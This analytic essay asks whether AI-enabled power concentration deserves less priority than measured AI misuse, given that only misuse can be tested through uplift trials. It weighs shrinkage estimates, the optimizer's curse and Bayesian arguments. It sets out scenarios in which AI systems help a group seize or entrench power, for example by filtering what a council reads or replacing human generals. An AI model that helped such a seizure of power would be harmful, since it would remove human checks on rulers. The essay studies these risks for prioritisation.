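# Untested AI Power Grabs and Measured Misuse: How Much Should the Difference in Evidence Count?

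## The two risks and how each is studied

Much of the work on AI safety concerns systems that might pursue goals nobody gave them. But even systems that reliably do what the people controlling them want can do great harm, because some of those people may want harmful things. One danger is misuse, in which attackers deliberately use AI to cause harm, mainly through biological weapons or cyberattacks. The other is power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain large, unchecked and lasting power over everyone else. Researchers, money and political attention are scarce, so anyone working on these dangers has to decide how much effort each deserves.

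Prominent people and organisations take both risks seriously. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the signers of an open letter that warned of AI-derived bioweapons and called for more safeguards, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its problem profile *Extreme power concentration*, ranks AI-enabled power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, though it says it is highly uncertain about the problem's scope.

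Researchers can study misuse by giving volunteers a current AI model and measuring whether they get better at a task an attacker would need to do. They cannot run that experiment on a seizure of power, and many of the scenarios involve AI much more capable than today's. People disagree about whether this difference in evidence is a reason to give power concentration less weight.

### What power concentration would look like

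80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex's AI matches human scientists at AI research, and very rapid progress follows. The US government, afraid that China will overtake it, merges all American AI development under a classified council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2035 AI systems from Apex and one other company draft most of the council's proposals and filter what its other members read. The executives could openly take over the council, but they already get the decisions they want.

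The rapid progress in this story is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, the improved systems do it faster, and the cycle repeats. Pimpale, in the essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who described it in 1965. If the explosion took hours or weeks, the first project to start would leave everyone else far behind. Pimpale expects systems like today's language models to need months or years, in which case several projects could accelerate at once, and perhaps none would gain a massive lead.

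An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of control over a state, made possible by AI systems. It is narrower than power concentration, which can happen without a coup, as in the Apex story. In such a coup, a president might send military robots that obey the president personally instead of the law to occupy the legislature. That would give one group control of one state, but 80,000 Hours notes that the group could still be far from controlling all the important decisions about the future.

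Tyrannies have usually ended sooner or later. The fear about AI is that one might not, because of lock-in, which is when a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, has become very hard to reverse. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines the extreme case as one in which AI lets one actor or a few acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched. The paper gives fairly concrete reasons for expecting entrenchment. Rulers have always needed generals and senior officials, who could turn against them, but loyal AI systems could do those people's work. Strikes would lose their force if the economy no longer needed human labour. Even a ruler's death might change little if AI systems went on governing by the ruler's values.

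### Decisive strategic advantage

Many of these scenarios give somebody an enormous lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Katja Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Its holder could form what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major global coordination problem.

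The closest historical case is the late 1940s, when the United States had atomic bombs and the means to deliver them and the Soviet Union had neither. Some American hawks argued for a preventive war, but no president ordered one. One reader of Grace's summary thought the United States could have used the bombs to dominate the world, but another pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army and industry to Germany.

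The case also shows why Pimpale wanted a different definition. Bostrom separates having the advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop all other actors from developing technology stronger than the holder's, while continuing to develop its own. Under this definition, a pathogen that killed 99 percent of humanity and spared a chosen few could be a decisive advantage for a terrorist group, but not for a democracy, which would never release it. Requiring political will makes the definition narrower than Bostrom's, but it is less demanding in another respect, since the holder need only freeze its rivals' progress. Pimpale argues that domination would follow in time, and that even an enforceable treaty could freeze that progress.

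On either definition, the advantage depends on what rivals can do. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. So a test of one AI model could not establish that its owner has such an advantage without information about what rivals have and how well they can defend themselves.

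Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposed a lower bar called a major strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala had in mind AI systems that turn on their creators, but the distinction also applies to people who control obedient systems. A group might do terrible damage, or capture one country, with far less power than it would need to rule the world.

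### How researchers measure uplift

The basic measure in studying misuse is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than comparable people do without it. A typical worry is someone with a basic scientific education who wants to make a biological weapon but fails at the laboratory work. That person might get further with an AI model that could explain each failure.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three main ways of studying such help. Automated tests give the model questions or multi-step tasks. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and try to elicit dangerous abilities from it. Uplift trials measure what people can do with the model. This comes closest to measuring the real risk, though the task is still a stand-in for an actual attack.

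Most uplift trials are randomized controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same task and the same amount of time. One group has access to AI, while the control group typically has only ordinary internet access. People who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or more motivated, but random assignment tends to even out such differences, so the researchers can attribute a remaining gap in performance to the AI.

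If 5 percent of people in the control group complete a task and 10 percent in the AI group do, the difference is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 2. A headline could correctly report either a gain of 5 points or a doubling. A rise from 40 to 45 percent is also a gain of 5 points, but the ratio is only about 1.1. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent is a doubling that adds one success per thousand attempts. Anyone estimating harm therefore needs the starting rate as well as the ratio, and some idea of how many people would try.

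A difference between groups in a trial is statistically significant if one at least that large would rarely arise by chance (often defined as less than 5 percent of the time) if the AI made no difference. A statistically significant effect may still be too small to matter, and a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

With 100 people in each group, luck alone would produce a gap of 5 points or more in either direction about one time in five, so the doubling in the example would not be statistically significant. With 1,000 people in each group, luck would produce such a gap less than once in ten thousand trials. Real trials are often small. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies, seven of which looked at misuse by attackers. The median study had 110 participants. If they were split evenly, each group would have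 55 people, and the example would compare about three successes with five or six.

Methodologists disagree about how to handle this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a much stricter significance cutoff for new causal claims, 0.5 percent instead of 5, and reporting the size of the effect with a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data. In the example with 100 people per group, a standard 95 percent interval would run from about 2 points worse with AI to 12 points better. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal significance testing for uplift studies altogether and recommends describing in detail how AI changes what participants do.

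Control groups are also hard to keep free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours and that ordinary search engines increasingly have AI built in. Either would tend to shrink the gap between the groups if the AI does help. The meaning of "uplift" also varies. *Principles and Guidelines* finds that some organisations use it for any improvement in human performance, some only for help to bad actors, and OpenAI occasionally for the improvement of one model over another.

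Researchers have no comparable trials for power concentration and instead study it through scenarios, definitions, historical cases and expert judgment. Company rules reflect this difference. Zhang reports that nearly all the safety policies published by leading AI developers set capability thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that crossing one triggers extra safeguards.

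### The testability objection

From this contrast one can build an argument for giving power concentration less weight:

1. Power-concentration scenarios assume that somebody gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Nobody has yet observed such an advantage.
3. Researchers can measure misuse uplift now, on current models.
4. Untested claims deserve less weight than tested ones.
5. So power concentration deserves less weight than misuse.

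No published work seems to set out all five steps together. The premises come from different sources, and people who accept one do not necessarily accept the rest.

Pimpale is the closest thing to a source for premise 1, writing that much AI policy thinking assumes a large enough lead in AI would permit world domination. The premise looks doubtful as a claim about every scenario. Stead and Hobbs list political, economic, military and epistemic forms of disempowerment (the last meaning control over what people know and believe), and mention a decisive strategic advantage only under the military one. The president with loyal robots needs to overpower only one country's institutions, which is a much smaller task than dominating the world. The evidence relevant to this premise comes from the details of the routes to power and from what past coups required.

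History supports premise 2. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano observes that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thinks is conceivable but unlikely. More recent writers see change on a smaller scale. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* argues that Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release, makes some routes to a coup more plausible because fewer people would have to take part in targeted disruption. *The coup that arrived early* goes further, arguing that the transition analysts of such coups expected has already partly arrived. Neither development amounts to world domination, so the premise still holds. The leading developer's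 lead over its rivals and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research would be better indicators of whether it will continue to hold.

The trials show that Premise 3 is true, but how much they establish is less clear. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that research on AI and biological risk was at an early stage and often speculative, and critics make the same complaint about power concentration. More trials have appeared since. But one of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people often fail to distinguish how well users do with AI today from how well they would do after a few more years of practice. The size of the measured effects, their connection to real attacks and how soon they go out of date are all relevant to this premise.

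The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which no trial can settle. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* comes close to this premise in asking for both a sound account of how an AI system would increase the risk and a robust way to test that account. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of people who differ about AI risk, reports that four speakers held a related view, that the harms that matter are concrete and near-term, while catastrophe from human-level AI is speculative or far away. But the concrete harms they meant were lost jobs and inequality, not biological or cyber attacks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a milder standard directly to power concentration. It argues that concentration by itself does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.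 A scenario could meet this standard by explaining the pathway, without any experiment. How strong premise 4 looks depends on how many steps of such a pathway researchers can check on current systems.

Experts who have estimated both risks do not seem to discount power grabs much for being untested. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. For each risk, those with relevant expertise estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continued. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The average estimate was 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks (95 percent interval 15.1 to 27.5) and 18.0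 percent for power centralization (12.1 to 24.8), and the intervals overlap for most of their length. These figures summarise beliefs and do not show that the experts were right to rate the two risks so similarly. The power centralization category is also broader than power concentration as defined here. It includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality, which may account for some of the 18 percent.

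## The case for giving less weight to risks that cannot yet be tested

Premise 4 claims that untested risks deserve less weight than tested ones. The best available defence of it comes from several writers who have given reasons for trusting a rough estimate, even an expert's, less than a well-grounded one. Most of them were writing about charities or human extinction, so how far their arguments apply to power concentration is a separate question.

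### Pulling noisy estimates towards a prior

Suppose one restaurant has three online reviews averaging 5 stars and another has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the 200 reviews. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this example in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) to argue against ranking causes by their estimated value alone. He describes a beer-rating site that deals with the problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, the restaurant with three reviews would score about 3.97 and the one with 200 about 4.70.

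The site's average serves as a prior, meaning what one believes about something before looking at the evidence on that particular case. Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, to work out how to combine a prior with an estimate when both have bell-shaped (normal) uncertainty. The answer is an average of the two in which the less uncertain one counts for more:

adjusted value = m + w × (E − m), where w = P ÷ (P + V)

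Here m is the mean of the prior and E is the estimate. P is the variance of the prior, which measures how widely the true values of such causes differ, and V is the variance of the estimate's error. (A variance is the square of the standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean.) The weight w runs from 0 for a worthless estimate to 1 for a perfect one.

We measure the value of a cause by the good that a million dollars of work on it would do, scaled so that the average cause has a value of 1. The prior then has a mean of 1, and we assume its variance is also 1.

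| Cause | Estimate | Error variance | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 3 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Speculative, large error | 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Speculative, smaller error | 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

With the large error, the speculative cause no longer looks more than three times as good as the measured one, but worse. This is a numerical version of the objection to prioritizing power concentration. But the speculative cause looks better again if the typical error is 2 units instead of 3, and the two causes tie at an error variance of about 4.6. Nobody knows the typical error in estimates of the value of work on power concentration, and it is hard to see how anyone could currently tell whether it is 2 units or 3.

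Assuming a small error for the measured cause is also optimistic if that cause is misuse. The value of preventing misuse depends on the number of attackers and the damage they would do, as well as on uplift, and the error variance has to include the uncertainty in all three.

Independent analyses can reduce the error in an estimate without any experiment, and Karnofsky puts more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. If three independent analyses each put the speculative cause at 10 with an error variance of 9, their average would have an error variance of 3, and the adjusted value would rise from 1.9 to 3.25. The gain would be smaller if the analysts shared assumptions, which is a concern for AI takeovers because people who write about them tend to read one another's work.

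Choosing a prior also takes judgment. Karnofsky reports that the beer site's rankings changed dramatically when it reduced the number of imaginary reviews. For power concentration, one could start from past fears that a new technology would let somebody rule the world, none of which has come true, or from attempts to seize control of a state, many of which have succeeded. These starting points would give very different priors, and Karnofsky himself doubts that anyone can usefully write such a prior down.

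Shrinkage can also raise an untested estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a comment on GiveWell's essay, said he would adjust a below-average estimate upwards. In the example, somebody who gave the speculative cause an estimate of 0, with an error variance of 9, should raise it to 0.9. So the formula moves weakly supported estimates closer to the prior, whether they rate the risk high or low.

Ord also objected that bell curves do not suit every subject. A normal prior has thin tails, so it treats values far from the mean as almost impossible and a very high estimate looks like a mistake. Suppose instead that one cause in a hundred is exceptional, with a true value scattered around 10 (again with a variance of 1). An estimate of 10 with an error variance of 9 then raises the chance that the cause is exceptional from 1 percent to about 37 percent, and the adjusted value rises from 1.9 to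 about 4.9. The measured cause stays at 2.6. Karnofsky replied that normal or log-normal curves are a more reasonable approximation than Ord allowed, and that most of his argument did not depend on them. The second point is fair for the general advice, but the ranking in the example does depend on the curve. The worst wars and pandemics have killed far more people than typical ones, which seems a good reason to expect fat tails in the value of preventing disasters.

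Karnofsky's argument has more force against people who appeal to the size of the stakes. He had met many who held that any imaginable chance of preventing extinction would outweigh everything else. Lock-in allows a similar argument about power concentration, since a tyranny that never ended would affect everyone who ever lived under it. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to this kind of reasoning in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They point out that no present concern can compete with even a 1 percent chance multiplied by a nearly infinite number of future people. The 1 percent is expert opinion about something unprecedented, and putting it in a formula makes it look like a measurement.

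Under the shrinkage formula, bigger claims of this kind can count for less. Take a prior with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a claimed value of X whose typical error is also X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), so a claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. This happens only because the error grows as fast as the claim, which is plausible for a stranger who demands money and threatens to harm a trillion people, but less plausible for somebody who explains how loyal AI systems could replace the generals a ruler now depends on. A case for working on power concentration also need not depend on a tiny chance of an enormous harm, because the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave their broader category a chance that was far from tiny.

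### The optimizer's curse

Errors in estimates do more damage when people choose a cause because its estimate was the highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who chooses this way should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose three options are all worth 0 and the estimates typically miss by 1. The highest estimate will usually be too high, and on average it overstates the truth by 0.85. With 30 options the overstatement is about 2, according to a textbook passage in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). Real differences between the options reduce the problem, but by less than the original paper reported. For true values one unit apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54.

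The curse also biases choices towards the options people know least about. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated a donor choosing among 30 charities. Their true effects all came from the same distribution, but the estimates for half of them had errors four times as large. A donor who took the highest estimate chose one of these speculative charities 93 percent of the time, and a better-evidenced one would usually have been the right choice. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives. Applying the shrinkage formula to every estimate before choosing did slightly better than that.

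This could apply to power concentration. People who worry about the long-term effects of AI have considered many possible futures, and they may have most overestimated the danger of the ones they find most alarming. People who study misuse also pick the most worrying attacks from a long list, but trials can expose some of their mistakes. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer’s curse and wrong-way reductions* (2019) points out that giving up on numbers would not help, since someone comparing causes by feel is still choosing the best-looking option from a set of uncertain ones.

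The simulation's result depends on the assumption that the speculative charities were no better on average than the others and that their true effects varied no more. titotal stresses that the right discount depends on the ratio between the spread of the errors and the spread of the true values. If both spreads double, the discount stays the same. In the earlier example, if the speculative cause belonged to a class whose true values had a variance of 9 instead of 1, its estimate of 10 would shrink only to 5.5, well above the estimate for the measured cause. Some feared power grabs are surely fantasies and others might be among the worst things that could happen, so a wide spread is at least plausible.

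Both spreads are hard to measure because nobody observes the true values. Partly for this reason, GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, but it does discount individual results that look fragile. For example, the evidence that treating children for worms raises their later incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups of one experiment, and according to titotal, GiveWell multiplies the estimated effect by 0.13.

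### Long chains of uncertain steps

A story about power concentration usually has many steps. AI has to speed up AI research, one project has to get far ahead, and its lead has to turn into military or political power. The people in charge have to want to use that power, everyone else has to fail to stop them, and the result has to last. If each of these six steps has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 26 percent chance. If each has a 60 percent chance, the total falls below 5 percent. So somebody who is moderately overconfident about every step can overestimate the probability of the conclusion more than fivefold. A detailed scenario makes this mistake easy because each step seems natural once the reader has accepted the one before.

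*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an essay contest, applies a version of this argument to catastrophe from out-of-control AI. If the probability of each step is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, a few combinations in which every step is likely can dominate the average. Bates's best estimate of the risk was 1.6 percent, while the range under discussion in the contest was 7 to 35 percent. The essay concludes that the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent.

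There is reason to doubt high estimates of risks that cannot yet be tested, but the average across possible risk levels still matters for decisions. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the true risk is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 20 percent. The risk is then probably negligible, yet the average is about 2 percent, which is the figure to use if the aim is to minimise expected harm.

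A bigger weakness of the argument is that several routes may lead to the same end. For example, a company could gain control of a government's advisers, or a president could use military robots to stay in office, and neither route requires the other. If a six-step route has a 4.7 percent chance of succeeding (60 percent at each step), the chance that at least one of four such independent routes succeeds is about 17 percent. But real routes are not independent. If all four required a decisive strategic advantage, their combined probability could not exceed the probability that somebody gains one. So the argument from long chains is much stronger if premise 1 is true and every scenario assumes such an advantage.

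Misuse also requires several steps. Somebody has to want to cause mass harm, get hold of a capable model, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. Trials cover only some of these steps. In a fair comparison, the risk estimates for both misuse and AI power grabs are therefore partly guesswork, though some of the steps in misuse have been measured.

Loi and colleagues even suspect the opposite bias is more usual, arguing that people who focus on the far future may give too little weight to complicated causal chains because short ones are easier to model. In their example, human rights violations erode democracy, which leaves societies unable to cooperate against threats to their existence. They concede that showing how common this bias is would take empirical research. But their example is close to power concentration, and they themselves reject speculative forecasts.

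### Checking and correcting

People who work on a measurable risk can find out when they are wrong. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse certain laboratory questions. Researchers can repeat an uplift trial with the new model, and if the volunteers do as well as before, the company knows it needs a better safeguard. But if campaigners persuaded a legislature to ban military robots that would obey a president's illegal orders, they would learn very little from ten years without a coup, since most countries go that long without one anyway. Even if the two risks were equally large, the same effort might achieve more against misuse because people would waste less of it.

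Forecasters also need feedback to keep their estimates accurate, and the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that it is missing for human extinction from AI. A forecaster can defend a probability by citing similar past events, a reliable theory, or a good record on other questions. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Extinction from AI has no comparable precedents and no such theory. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and specialist forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, a quarter of the experts still put the risk by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters put it at almost zero.

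A good track record would also not be enough to show that someone's estimates of very rare risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better, so people could exaggerate very rare dangers for their whole careers without anybody noticing. Larger exaggerations would take far fewer forecasts to detect. By Narayanan and Kapoor's formula, detecting a forecaster who never went below 10 percent would take something like ten thousand forecasts, which is still far more than most experts make.

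Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker against power concentration than against extinction, because history has plenty of coups and dictatorships to learn from, even if none involved advanced AI. They also limit the argument to public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and a guess doesn't provide one. They don't object to academic forecasting, and they think forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. So the argument would count against halting AI development on the basis of an estimate, for example, but it has little bearing on how researchers or donors should divide their time. One reader replied that if the probabilities are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

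*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, defines a speculative risk as one that may actually be zero, where further research might settle whether it is. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already fixed, and further measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war in the next decade is not a speculative risk in this sense, because its probability depends mostly on events that have not happened yet.

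In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the label "speculative" to catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions. They list concentration of power separately, with inequality and mass surveillance, and argue that these risks become far more important than the catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. So two of the best-known critics of speculative AI risk do not conclude that concentration of power deserves less weight. However, the concentration they describe is mostly gradual, and they doubt that it threatens humanity's existence. A sudden takeover by a group with a decisive strategic advantage fits their definition of a speculative risk quite well, since such an advantage may turn out to be impossible.

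A risk should not have low priority just because it is speculative. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes this point, and the asteroid example seems to support it. Astronomers who thought the risk might be zero still took more measurements, which cost little compared with the damage an impact would do.

Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, asks for a stronger justification when governments act on anticipated harms than when they act on demonstrated ones. But it also applies this caution to misuse. They accept that AI creates biological and cyber risks, but would rather screen orders for synthetic DNA and help hospitals and power grids defend themselves than restrict which models companies can release. They also warn, in *AI as Normal Technology*, that keeping powerful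 AI in few hands could concentrate power. Evidence of a measured risk can therefore justify research and defences without justifying every policy against it, and some of those policies could increase the untested risk of a power grab.

The feedback argument has a more basic limit, because a risk's size doesn't depend on how easy it is to measure. titotal gives the example of buying a games console, which a donor can be completely certain will save no lives. If power concentration were ten times as dangerous as misuse, work on it could be worth more even if people wasted most of their effort. Loi and colleagues complain that formal methods favour whatever is easiest to calculate, and uplift percentages are much easier to calculate than the weakening of a constitution.

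What people can measure also changes. In 2011, in a comment on GiveWell's essay, Amodei called biological warfare an enormous potential problem but said it seemed "too far in the future for us to do much about it now", apart from some basic precautions. Fifteen years later, researchers were running trials of biological uplift.

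## The case for keeping the weight on power concentration

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses" appearing in a datacenter around 2027, with 50 million AI workers, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. If the workers obey, he sees two dangers from misuse. Terrorists or disturbed loners could use some of them to cause mass destruction, and a government or company could use them to seize power. He thinks we should worry about the seizure of power "likely substantially more so", even though nobody can test for it the way his company, Anthropic, now tests its models for biological risks.

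Amodei separates the use of AI to seize power from its use for destruction because the two threats come from different people. Anyone who wants to seize power has to overcome everybody else, so he worries most about actors who are already strong or close to the best AI. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, but his list also includes democratic governments and AI companies such as his own. Destruction takes much less strength if the weapon is hard to defend against, so for that threat he worries about the large number of small actors. Uplift trials suit the study of destruction fairly well because ordinary volunteers can stand in for an amateur attacker, but not for a government with an army and its own datacenters.

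Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a longer case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. They concede the premise of the testability objection, that AI would need abilities far beyond those it had when they wrote in April 2025 before it noticeably raised the risk of a coup. Their subject is AI that surpasses top human experts at things like weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. Many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar considered that likely enough to justify preparing.

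Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, so its agreement with the Forethought report is not independent support. The profile gives power concentration the organisation's highest priority rating, yet it calls the economic routes to such power "quite speculative" and describes its own depth as exploratory. The rating is high partly because the problem is neglected. Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on it and, as of September 2025, one public round of grants, worth $4 million. An extra person may achieve more on a neglected risk than on a somewhat likelier one that many people already work on, so someone could accept the rating and still think the evidence is poor. The profile nevertheless advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, because nobody yet knows what works and clumsy efforts could backfire.

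### What the absence of evidence shows

The defenders' main reply to the testability objection is that their claim concerns future systems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that if AI stayed at its current level forever, she would worry about moderate concentrations of power but not very much about extreme ones. She doesn't expect today's models to give anybody a decisive strategic advantage, and neither does a sceptic who thinks nobody will ever have one, so the fact that today's models haven't done so does little to settle their disagreement.

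Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. Suppose somebody starts with a 10 percent probability that a decisive advantage will become possible. Picture 1,000 possible worlds, in 100 of which it will. Suppose that nothing is visible yet in 95 of those 100, and that there is nothing to see in the other 900. That leaves 995 worlds that look like ours, and the advantage is coming in 95 of them:

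(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.095 ÷ 0.995 ≈ 9.5 percent

So the lack of evidence barely changes the probability. But if nothing were visible yet in only 50 of the 100 worlds, the lack of evidence would cut the probability almost in half, to 50 ÷ 950, or about 5.3 percent.

The two sides could agree on the formula and on the initial 10 percent. They disagree about the middle number, which is the chance of seeing no sign of a decisive advantage so far if one is coming. Defenders would put it high because the necessary AI doesn't exist yet, and because anyone gaining such an advantage would have good reason to hide it. Sceptics would put it lower because they would expect early signs, such as one developer pulling ahead of the rest or armies handing control of their weapons to AI.

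The middle number also depends on when the advantage would arrive. We should probably see some signs already of an advantage due next year, but we shouldn't expect any of one 20 years away. Suppose the 10 percent is made up of 5 percent for an advantage within a few years and 5 percent for a later one. If the chance of seeing nothing yet is 50 percent in the early case and 96 percent in the late one, then seeing nothing cuts the early possibility to 2.6 percent and leaves the late one at 4.9 percent. Because the lack of evidence counts more against an advantage the closer it is supposed to be, it is hard to argue both that a decisive advantage may be very close and that the lack of evidence for it means little.

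If no present observation could lower someone's estimate, the facts would hardly constrain it. For that to happen, the chance of a year without warning signs, if the danger is real, would have to be exactly 100 percent. Anyone who chose that number would also have to give up on early warnings, since there would never be any to see. A defender who says 95 percent is in a better position, because ten such years would lower an original estimate of 10 percent to about 6.2 percent if that chance stayed the same each year. The appeal to secrecy is more troubling, because a well-hidden plot looks just like no plot, and someone who relies heavily on this argument can explain away any amount of silence.

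In reply, the defenders can name findings that would make them less worried. 80,000 Hours accepts that power might stay distributed if, for example, automating AI research speeds up progress only slightly, or if AI is not much more persuasive than people. Researchers can already collect evidence on both. Evidence could therefore count against the claim, though less decisively than against a claim about uplift, which a single large trial could seriously weaken.

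### Acting before the evidence arrives

Survivors of a biological attack could tighten the rules, but those who would keep the weight on power concentration doubt that people could correct their mistake after a seizure of power. Besides the earlier reasons to expect lock-in, 80,000 Hours points out that a single power ruling the whole world would have no foreign enemies to bring it down. If they are right, ignoring the danger if it is real would be a permanent mistake, while preparing for it if it is not would mostly waste time and money.

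The contrast is less sharp than that. Pandemic deaths are also irreversible, and nobody has observed an AI-run regime, so its durability is as untested as the rest of the scenario. Irreversibility is a reason to care more about the risk if it is real, but it doesn't make the risk more likely.

A better argument for acting early is that agreement on precautions may be easiest before there is any evidence of AI power grabs. Forethought argues that even very powerful leaders have good reason to support limits while nobody knows who will get the chance to seize power, because each of them might be the loser. A leader who already had a clear lead would have much less reason to agree, and might remove existing limits. For misuse, evidence seems to make agreement easier. Proof that AI had helped terrorists make a biological weapon would probably make almost every government keener on safeguards,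 since, as Amodei notes, even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks.

Amodei knows from experience that acting early has drawbacks. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that rules written before anyone understands a risk can miss the real danger. With a rigid list of requirements like those in Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, he says, items that matter very little can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort. He also warns of a "surprise seizure of power", but the mandatory tests he proposes cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research. He proposes legal limits to prevent seizures of power, including a ban on domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and a requirement that such weapons be subject to oversight by courts and legislatures. Lawmakers can write those rules without an uplift figure.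 The difference in evidence affects which measures Amodei chooses, but he doesn't treat it as a reason to worry less about seizures of power.

Some people think that Amodei himself demands too much evidence. Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes Harlan Stewart's complaint that the AI industry defines "empirical evidence" so narrowly that the only choice left is to keep building and see what happens. Stewart thinks developers should have to show that their project won't destroy the world, rather than critics having to prove that it will. He was writing about AI systems that escape human control, but his complaint applies equally to the testability objection.

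Amodei tells those who consider an AI takeover inevitable that clean-sounding stories about AI often turn out to be wrong. His own account of how a government could use 50 million geniuses to dominate the world is also a clean-sounding story, so the same warning applies to it. He can fairly reply that he claims only a serious possibility, and he does say that much stronger government action should wait for stronger evidence of imminent danger.

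### Forecasts of rapid progress

How long it is safe to wait depends on how fast AI is improving. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, the systems that worried Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar could exist within about a year.

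Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, they had estimated less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

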